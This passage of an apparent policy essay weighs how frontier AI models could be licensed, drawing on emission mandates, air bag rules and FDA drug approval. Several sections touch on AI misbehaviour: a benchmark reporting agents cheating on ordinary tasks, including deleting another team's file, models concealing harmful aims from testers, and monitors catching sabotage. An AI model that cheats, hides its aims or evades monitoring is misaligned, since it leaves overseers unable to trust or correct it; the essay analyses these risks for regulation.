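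*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy.

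Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

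A standard might require that a model not double a beginner's chance of success. The interval includes both no help and more than a doubling, so this trial could not have settled whether the 2025 models met that standard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the work proved much harder. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

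A trial used for licensing would also need to be faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of this one, and the results came out six months after the last session. A regulator would have to either delay each release for most of a year to wait for such a trial or license the model on evidence about its predecessors.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The models and their users' skills have both improved since. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even the few who finished did not show that they could do the work on their own without this help.

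Anthropic's decision on its latest model depended more on expert judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model describes two biology and chemistry thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold.

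*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card on exercises in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

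Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents regularly, agrees that the model probably falls below the threshold. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have reached it. If 15 working days is below the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether 30 would be above it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic held its September judgment on the previous model "with some uncertainty", and had revised the threshold itself by August. The threshold identifies a hazard clearly but describes the level only in words, and the company that decides whether a model has reached it also wants to sell the model.

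A standard would also have to specify which version of a model it covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use, has looser ones. A limit on capability would treat the two alike, but a limit on what users can extract might allow Fable and forbid Mythos.

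Gray Swan's test, published in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

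A buyer could sensibly use differences that large to choose a model, but they are less useful for judging whether a model meets a threshold. The interval for Opus 5.5, assuming Gray Swan used the 95 percent level, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test could not establish whether the model met a limit of 5 percent. Even a model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios might cheat in up to 11 percent of similar ones, assuming the scenarios were a random sample. Repeating each scenario five times doesn't change that much. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

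### What a standard could specify now

A regulator could write a usable standard today for some kinds of misuse, especially cyberattack. A test of a dangerous ability is more conclusive when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without cheating, that one success shows it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Such tests are therefore better for deciding when to require protections than for certifying that a model is safe. The standard would require specified protections once a model shows a specified dangerous ability, and a new test after each upgrade until then.

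The protections could have their own pass mark. They might pass, for example, if ten skilled attackers with full public access tried for 500 hours and failed to get help with a listed weapon. Nobody could prove that 500 is the right number, just as NHTSA could not prove that 25 miles per hour was right for the unbelted crash test. But developers would know what to aim for, and the regulator could raise the number when attackers improved. Biological risks are harder to test than cyberattack risks because the real test takes weeks in a laboratory, and a written virology exam may be a poor measure of what a beginner can do there.

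Security against theft is similar. A regulator can hire a team to try to steal the model's weights, and can set the team's budget, its starting access and how long the developer must resist the attempt.

Nobody can yet write such a standard for the absence of harmful aims. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models, meaning aims that conflict with what the company intended, is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and its own alignment tests. On each ground alone, it rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the four make a strong case if they are independent, but a model good at concealing its aims could have fooled both the people who worked with earlier versions and the people running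 the tests.

In September, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change seems sensible, but "low" as a legal standard would fail the *Chrysler* court's requirement of objectivity.

Control of much stronger systems is even harder to test, because testers cannot sample the behavior of a model that does not exist. If a monitoring system catches 99 percent of sabotage attempts by today's models, that figure applies only to those models. Extending it to a model that is far better at planning and deception would require a causal theory like the one engineers have for crashes. Testers could wait until the stronger model exists, but they would then have to run it to find out whether they can control it.

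For now, the most defensible reason to approve a model is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims are. Testers can partly check this because it is a claim about ability. Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

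## Standards that demand what industry cannot yet do

Even if nobody can yet show that a powerful model is safe, a government could set a safety standard and leave developers to work out how to meet it. Such a technology-forcing rule needs a target beyond industry's current abilities, a deadline, and a penalty for missing it.

### Whether firms believe the threat

The penalty for missing such a standard is hard to make credible. If every carmaker misses a deadline, the regulator must either close the industry or back down, and everyone knows in advance that it will back down. Economists call this a commitment problem.

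Suppose a regulator sets an emissions standard that carmakers cannot yet meet, with a deadline. The carmakers decide how much to spend on research, and at the deadline the regulator looks at the results and either enforces the standard or relaxes it. If closing the industry would cost the public $100 billion and another year of dirty cars would cost $5 billion, a regulator that cares about the public will relax the standard. A carmaker that would have to spend $1 billion on the research, and would lose $10 billion if it were closed, will do the research only if it puts the chance of closure above 10 percent. Because it can predict that the regulator will relax the standard, it puts that chance close to zero and does not do the research.

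A smaller penalty can work better because the carmaker will believe that the regulator would impose it. A fine of $300 on each of 5 million cars comes to $1.5 billion, which the regulator can collect without shutting the carmaker down. The carmaker will spend the $1 billion needed to comply rather than pay the fine.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) analyses a more detailed version of this game, with competition between firms. A monopolist, or an industry whose firms act together, has a reason to hold back research so that the regulator lowers the standard. A firm with rivals also has a reason to innovate, because a strict standard may hurt its rivals more.

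Suppose two firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and the price falls in a straight line as total output *Q* rises, so that the price is *a* − *bQ*. If a firm's cost per unit is *c* and its rival's is *r*, its profit before research spending is

(a − 2c + r)² / 9b

With *a* at 100, *b* at 1 and both firms' costs at 40, each firm earns 400. If a new standard adds 2 to the cost of the firm that did the research and 10 to its rival's, the first firm's profit rises to 484 and the rival's falls to 196. In this model, a firm gains from a stricter standard if the standard raises its rival's costs by more than twice as much as its own and the research cost less than the gain. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules.

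Puller's model assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and that research always pays off. A real regulator often can't tell a firm that tried and failed from one that hardly tried, which makes stalling safer for the firm.

### The 1970 Clean Air Act

Congress already had reason to suspect American carmakers of stalling. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on those controls. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, this left both regulators and firms short of information about what was possible.

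At the end of 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year than the 1970 limits allowed. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. The new limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Congress also included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith and showed that the technology was not available, if the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise, and if the delay was essential to the public interest.

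Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all applied in the spring of 1972, and EPA turned them down in May. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), which decided the American companies' appeal, describes how thin EPA's evidence was. The agency had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay within them. EPA therefore predicted each company's result with a formula:

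emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars as they aged, EPA multiplied the emissions at 4,000 miles by an average deterioration factor of 0.80. This meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, and EPA never explained why they would not deteriorate. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass at 0.24 with EPA's factor but fail badly at 0.75 with the academy's.

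An EPA official had argued that the agency should refuse a suspension when in doubt, because it could relax the limits later if the refusal proved mistaken but could not take back a suspension that nobody needed. The court thought this overlooked the harm a late relaxation would do to the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the new controls made cars drive worse. If General Motors failed in 1974 and EPA then relaxed the limits, Ford would have tooled up to build cleaner cars that buyers liked less. The court also noted the academy's finding that a one-year delay would add little pollution, because the limits for 1974 were already fairly strict.

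EPA had the theoretical authority to shut down the industry, but about one American job in seven depended on cars, and the court said this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised". The carmakers presumably knew this already. The court sent the case back to EPA and told it to show that its predictions were reliable.

In the *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works (1973), EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay but set interim limits. California, which had about a tenth of the country's new car sales, got limits strict enough to require a catalytic converter on every car. The rest of the country got looser limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, which he thought most models could meet without a converter. Ford and General Motors had said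 they could manage a limited introduction, and Ruckelshaus required one. He wanted them to learn to mass-produce converters on a tenth of their cars first, so that a defect or parts shortage would not stop all their factories at once.

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe that holds a ceramic coated with metals such as platinum. As exhaust passes over the metal, unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Carmakers fitted converters to most 1975 models nationwide, including many that could have met the limits without them. Even the looser interim limits were about 83 percent below emissions from uncontrolled cars.

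The full limits took much longer. Congress postponed them in 1974, EPA granted another year in 1975, and Congress postponed them again in August 1977, shortly before the 1978 models went on sale. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards* lists the dates when they took effect.

| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
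|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

Nitrogen oxides took the longest to control because a converter has to remove oxygen from them while adding oxygen to the other two pollutants. Three-way converters, which were in most cars by 1981, can do both, but only if a sensor and a computer keep the mixture of fuel and air almost exactly right.

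### How much the Act forced

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether converters would have come without regulation, using 2,098 American patents on automobile emission control filed between 1970 and 1998. Filings rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, and rose again around the time of the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990. Higher compliance costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, after allowing for patenting in car technology generally. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the deadlines, the relationship was weakly negative.

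The pattern held for suppliers as well as carmakers. This matters because the carmakers at first preferred to adjust their existing engines, while companies with expertise in catalysts and ceramics, such as Engelhard and Corning, had a strong incentive to sell them a new part.

Patents are a rough measure of innovation, since a trivial invention counts as much as the three-way converter. Lee and colleagues also consider it possible that filings fell in the late 1970s because engineers had already solved the main problems. But filings followed the law closely enough, in two separate periods, that the Act was probably responsible for much of the innovation.

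Some companies seem to have believed the threat more than others. *Regulator credibility*, a short summary of this research, reports that General Motors and Ford invested heavily. It also cites a 2005 suggestion by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted EPA would enforce the Act.

### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board tried to force a bigger change by requiring that 2 percent of the cars the largest manufacturers sold in the state in 1998 have no emissions, rising to 10 percent in 2003. In practice the rule meant battery-powered cars, though it did not name a technology.

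Batteries at the time were heavy and expensive, and a typical electric car had a range of less than 100 miles. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 in return for promises of small demonstration fleets. It later gave manufacturers partial credit for hybrids and very clean gasoline cars, and by 2003 it had replaced most of the original target. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its EV1 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them.

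Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate "a good example of overreach" that led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, view it more favorably, crediting it with encouraging zero-emission prototypes and very clean hybrids. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, also found in 2000 that electric vehicle patents rose after the mandate, although laptop and phone makers were investing heavily in batteries at the same time.

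The claim about hybrids is plausible but hard to prove. Toyota launched the Prius in Japan in 1997, when hybrids earned no credit in California. Hart says Toyota built the car because it saw an opportunity its competitors had missed, which is what Puller's model would predict of a firm with a technical lead.

Battery cars did not pass 10 percent of California's new car sales until about 2022, nearly two decades after the original deadline. By then Tesla had shown that people would buy them for their speed and style, and had earned useful income by selling its surplus credits to other carmakers. Subsidies and a steep fall in battery prices also helped, so the mandate was only partly responsible for the growth in sales.

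In 2022 California ordered an end to sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Hart had written that companies innovate more when they cannot appeal to a higher authority, and that California's special standing under the Clean Air Act blocked appeals to the federal government. But in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission the rule depended on, and California sued. The revocation may convince companies that spent the intervening years lobbying instead of building electric cars that they made the right choice.

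### Air bags

The government first proposed to require automatic crash protection in 1969 and soon set a deadline in the mid-1970s. The *Chrysler* ruling on the test dummy stopped that version of the rule in 1972. General Motors still prepared on its own to sell air bags in large numbers. Lee and colleagues report that it ordered 100,000 sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags between 1974 and 1976, then gave up and joined the opposition.

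In 1977 the Transportation Department issued a rule requiring cars, starting with the 1982 models, to have either air bags or belts that wrapped around people automatically. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of those belts would have been easy to detach permanently. NHTSA, by then under President Reagan, concluded that owners would detach them and that the rule might save few lives, and it cancelled the whole requirement.

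Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required air bags, but it had not considered doing so. The court counted about 60 official notices in which the government had imposed, amended or withdrawn the requirement, and remarked that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The ruling required NHTSA to reconsider and give reasons, but did not order anyone to install air bags.

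The next rule, in 1984, phased in automatic protection, starting with 10 percent of 1987 models and reaching all 1990 models, and still allowed belts instead of air bags. Chrysler made driver air bags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, by which time buyers had become willing to pay for safety. In 1991, Congress required air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the air bag with the catalytic converter and argue that cost and complexity do not explain the different outcomes. NHTSA could postpone its own rule whenever the industry pressed hard enough, while EPA could grant only a one-year delay and only Congress could grant a longer one. Lee and colleagues object that this account ignores how the technology itself developed. They found that higher compliance costs were associated with more air bag patents,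 so the rule seems to have encouraged invention even while nobody had to install air bags. Both accounts could be right, since politics can delay a product's adoption without stopping research on it.

People died because of the delay. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags had saved about 50,000 people by 2017. Science Serving Society's *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* criticizes the government's reliance on air bags but still credits them with cutting total road deaths by almost 5 percent in 2003, or roughly 2,000 deaths.

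Requiring airbags sooner would also have killed people. The airbags that later killed children and small adults had met the standard. If the 1970s deadline had held, similar airbags might have gone into tens of millions of cars at a time when children often rode unbelted in front. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the mandate, each side later accused the other of having known about the danger for years.

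### When forcing works

Hart's review of research on environmental rules lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, including competition, credible enforcement and regulators who understand the industry. Hart warns that no combination of them guarantees innovation. The three car cases suggest a shorter list of conditions.

The target has to be measurable. In 1973 the carmakers disputed whether they could reach 0.41 grams per mile, but laboratory tests could measure how close they were, and engineers who got from 3 grams to 1.5 knew they were making progress. The air bag rule was delayed for years because NHTSA had no crash-test dummy that gave consistent readings.

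Somebody also needs a rough idea of how to reach the target. EPA's 500 test cars showed that catalysts were the most promising route and that the remaining problems were mostly durability and mass production, though they did not prove that the limits were achievable. California could measure zero emissions, but it had no sign that a battery cheap and light enough for ordinary buyers was a few years away.

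The penalty for missing a standard has to rise in steps small enough that the government can impose it. The 1970 Act allowed fines of up to $10,000 per car when a new car cost about $4,000, which amounted to a ban on sales. Ruckelshaus got around this by varying the standard instead, with stricter limits in one state and looser ones elsewhere. When Congress set fuel economy standards in 1975, it chose a fine of $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a company missed the standard. A company that fell one mile per gallon short on a million cars owed $50 million, which the government could collect without shutting the company down. But a rich company may simply pay such a fine, as some makers of luxury cars did.

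Finally, the public has to be able to bear the harm while the deadline slips, as it usually will. Dirty air kills people, so the delay after 1975 did harm. But the damage built up gradually, each year's cars were cleaner than the last, and no single year's delay was irreversible.

### Whether a licence could force alignment research

A law could bar developers from releasing a new frontier model until they have shown that it is safe, including that it has no harmful aims of its own. Lawmakers would hope that developers then put as much effort into alignment, which means giving models the aims their makers intend, as carmakers put into catalytic converters.

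There is a fair case for this. Under the July FRONTIER text, the strictest duties applied only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI, and companies of that size can afford extensive safety research. They are few and compete fiercely, so the first to meet a strict standard would have the market for new models to itself until the others caught up. Outside firms could sell them safety tools, as Engelhard and Corning sold parts to Detroit's carmakers.

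*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulating sulfur dioxide from power plants did more to spur invention than public research spending did, and that even the expectation of regulation helped. A licensing law might therefore increase spending on safeguards before it took effect.

The threat to refuse a licence would also be more believable than the one carmakers faced in 1970. Refusing to certify the 1975 models would have left carmakers with almost nothing to sell. An AI developer that is refused a licence for its next model can keep selling its current one, so a regulator could refuse without putting the company out of business. The threat would be less believable if refusal seemed likely to give a foreign competitor the lead.

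The first objection to such standards is that harmful aims cannot be measured the way car emissions can, in grams per mile. Developers forced to pass a bad test would research how to pass it. That might be worse than no rule, because a model that had become better at hiding its aims would receive a licence.

A vague target also lets companies dispute the standard, which is cheaper than doing the research to meet it. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, repeats the observation that lawyers and lobbyists cost much less than pollution control. Carmakers at least faced limits in grams, a unit they could not dispute. An AI developer could argue for years, in good faith, about what counts as a harmful aim and which experts should judge.

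Researchers also don't know which methods will produce adequate safeguards. Several are promising, such as studying a model's internal workings, but there is no equivalent of a test car that had met the emissions limits once. The problem also gets harder as models become more capable. A converter that cleaned the exhaust of a 1975 car would still work on the next year's car if the engine were similar, but a safeguard for today's models may not work on stronger ones.

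Delaying a standard is more dangerous for frontier AI than for cars. If a regulator under pressure grants an extension, as Congress did in 1977, partial compliance may not bring the kind of benefit that a car 83 percent cleaner does. A model that behaves properly in 83 percent of situations, or even 99.9 percent, might still do something catastrophic in the rest. If the regulator refuses an extension, the public goes without whatever good the new model would have done, and the developer may still run it internally unless the law covers that too.

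These objections are much weaker for safeguards that testers can already measure. A regulator could raise the time that safeguards must withstand skilled attackers from 500 hours to 5,000 over three years, even if no developer yet knows how to reach the higher figure. If a model falls short, the regulator could limit its number of customers, with a lower limit for a larger shortfall. The same approach would suit security against theft.

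For alignment, regulators would first need to force companies to develop a way to measure it. General Motors' crash dummy shows that companies can produce a usable test when the rules depend on one. A developer would have an interest in a test that its own models pass, but outsiders could check the test. Researchers already deliberately train models with hidden aims to see whether auditors can find them. A regulator could try a proposed test on such models and refuse to adopt it if it missed too many of the aims. Planted aims may be easier to find than those that develop by accident, so a good score would still leave some doubt about the test.

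## Approval before sale, the drug model

American law has never set a level of safety that every medicine must reach. A cancer drug that makes patients very ill can be legal even if a headache pill with much milder side effects is not. The law specifies how a manufacturer must prove its case and leaves the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Since nobody can name a safe level for frontier AI either, drug approval is an obvious model for an AI licence.

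### What a drug company has to prove

From 1938, a company had to apply to FDA before selling a new drug. But FDA could consider only safety, and the application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Since then, FDA has had to approve each new drug, and the manufacturer has had to show that the drug works.

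Under the current statute, as published on govinfo, FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not tested its safety by "all methods reasonably applicable", if the tests do not show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell whether it is safe. FDA must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works.

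None of these grounds contains a number. A later amendment required FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, but did not change the criteria for approval. The July FRONTIER text also relied on a balance of benefit and risk, but it left the method of measuring them to the verifiers, whereas drug law specifies the method. Drug law also makes a lack of information a reason to refuse approval.

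### How "well-controlled" got its meaning

FDA spelled out the method in regulations it issued in 1970, which the Supreme Court summarised in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). A study needs a written plan, a sound way of choosing subjects, steps to reduce bias, a comparison with a control group and a stated method of analysis. The company has to test a drug of fixed identity, strength, quality and purity. It cannot rely on uncontrolled studies alone, and FDA ignores isolated case reports.

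Hynson sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA had warned the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but allowed the drug because the old law covered only safety. When the new law required proof of effectiveness, Hynson submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA withdrew its approval without a hearing.

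The court endorsed the strict rules, noting that Congress considered doctors' impressions "treacherous". It let FDA refuse a hearing to any company whose evidence plainly fell short of the regulations, although most of the justices thought Hynson had submitted enough to deserve one. That power depends on precise rules because, as OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* explains, FDA may not deny a hearing if its regulations are too vague to show conclusively from the papers that the evidence fails.

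Meanwhile, expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed about 4,000 drugs that FDA had cleared for safety before 1962. The panels found no substantial evidence for 70 percent of the manufacturers' roughly 16,500 claims. Only 434 of the drugs worked for everything on their labels. But Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, quotes FDA as telling Congress that by 1984 it had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use. Even so, a system that relied on manufacturers' and doctors' confidence had allowed thousands of unsupported claims.

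Removing the drugs that failed took much longer than identifying them. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in May 2026 on a group of hormone combinations whose file dates from 1976. A few cases are still open, and those drugs may stay on sale until FDA decides. Their makers gain from every year of delay, unlike the maker of a new drug, which loses money while it waits for a decision. An AI licensing law that covered only new models would create the same problem with the models already on sale.

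The standard of proof can also change without a new statute. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials. Since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. In 2020 more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market that way, according to BioPharma Dive. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would now be the norm. The confirmatory evidence they allow can include animal studies and data on similar drugs.

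A drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. How much protection the FDA's new single-trial policy gives up therefore depends on the confirmatory evidence, which officials will judge case by case. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

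### What the stages of testing protect

After testing a drug on animals, a company must notify FDA before giving it to people. FDA has 30 days to object. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, who take small doses that researchers increase gradually. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and helps the company choose a dose. In phase 3, usually with 300 to 3,000 patients, researchers test whether the drug works and look for less common side effects. Phase 4 takes place after approval.

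The small first stage of human trials limits the harm from a mistake. In 2006 six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure within a day or so, but survived. The animal tests had failed to predict the reaction, but only six people had received the drug.

Testing a fixed product makes the results relevant to what patients will later take. If the company changes the formula, it has to show that the earlier evidence still applies. Trials include a comparison group because people often get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* names three: spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

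The last trials are small compared with the number of people who will eventually take the drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A fatal reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a one in four chance of appearing at least once in a trial that size. If 20 million people then take the drug, the reaction will kill about 2,000 of them.

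### The heart drugs that caused deaths

A well-run trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so cardiologists assumed that they also prevented deaths. Fleming's *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* reports that between 250,000 and 500,000 Americans a year were taking them for this purpose. Many doctors thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo instead.

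The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so anyway, starting in 1987. It enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack and whose extra beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs. Researchers then randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 percent) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. If everyone taking the drugs had faced the same extra risk, the drugs would have caused 12,000 to 24,000 deaths in ten months, though many of those patients probably differed from the ones in the trial.

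The extra beats were a surrogate, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. Fleming, a biostatistician, says a reliable surrogate must be correlated with the outcome and must capture the treatment's whole effect on it. The extra beats met the first condition but not the second, because the drugs also harmed the heart in some way that did not show up in the count of extra beats.

The second condition is hard to verify. In one trial of about 4,000 surgical patients, an antibiotic ointment cut the share who carried a dangerous bacterium in their noses from 21.3 percent to 4.6 percent, but 2.3 percent of patients got wound infections from the bacterium with the ointment and 2.4 percent without it. Researchers usually need many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome before they can rely on the surrogate, and then only for one disease and one class of drug.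 Fleming concludes that measuring the real outcome directly is easier.

Doctors had also come to use flecainide for purposes the FDA had not approved. The agency approved it in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, but American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. After CAST, some doctors may have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they avoided the drug in several heart conditions the trial had not covered.

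### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Testing drugs on outcomes such as survival can take years, and people with fatal diseases may not live that long. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must confirm the benefit in a later trial.

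The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how approval before sale can go wrong. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because they seemed certain to fail, then reanalysed the data and found signs of a benefit at high doses in one of them. FDA's outside advisers voted against the drug by ten to none, with one uncertain. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and gave Biogen nine years to confirm a benefit (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* describes these events). According to *A review of public comments*, the advisers had never discussed whether amyloid was a suitable surrogate for clinical benefit, because an official had told them that FDA was not considering accelerated approval. Few patients took the drug, and Biogen stopped selling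 it in 2024.

Amyloid may have some value as a surrogate. *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules* reports that lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over 18 months in a large trial. But a regulator should trust a surrogate least when trials of the real outcome conflict, and the FDA switched to amyloid after the trials had produced conflicting results.

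Government inspectors thought the case unusual. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) found problems with 3 of the 24 approvals it reviewed. The record for cancer drugs is worse. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counted about 194 uses of surrogates since 1992. In about a third of them, FDA was accepting the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time, often with weak or no evidence linking it to survival. In 2022, Congress responded to the delays in confirmatory trials by letting FDA require that such a trial begin before approval.

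### Vioxx and harm after approval

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year, a trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it.

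In 2004 Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In the trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Doctors had little chance of noticing this, because heart attacks are common and a doctor whose patient has one cannot tell whether a painkiller caused it. Reports from ordinary use work well for detecting unusual, sudden reactions, but detecting an increase in a common harm requires a comparison group after approval as well as before.

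### What refusals cost

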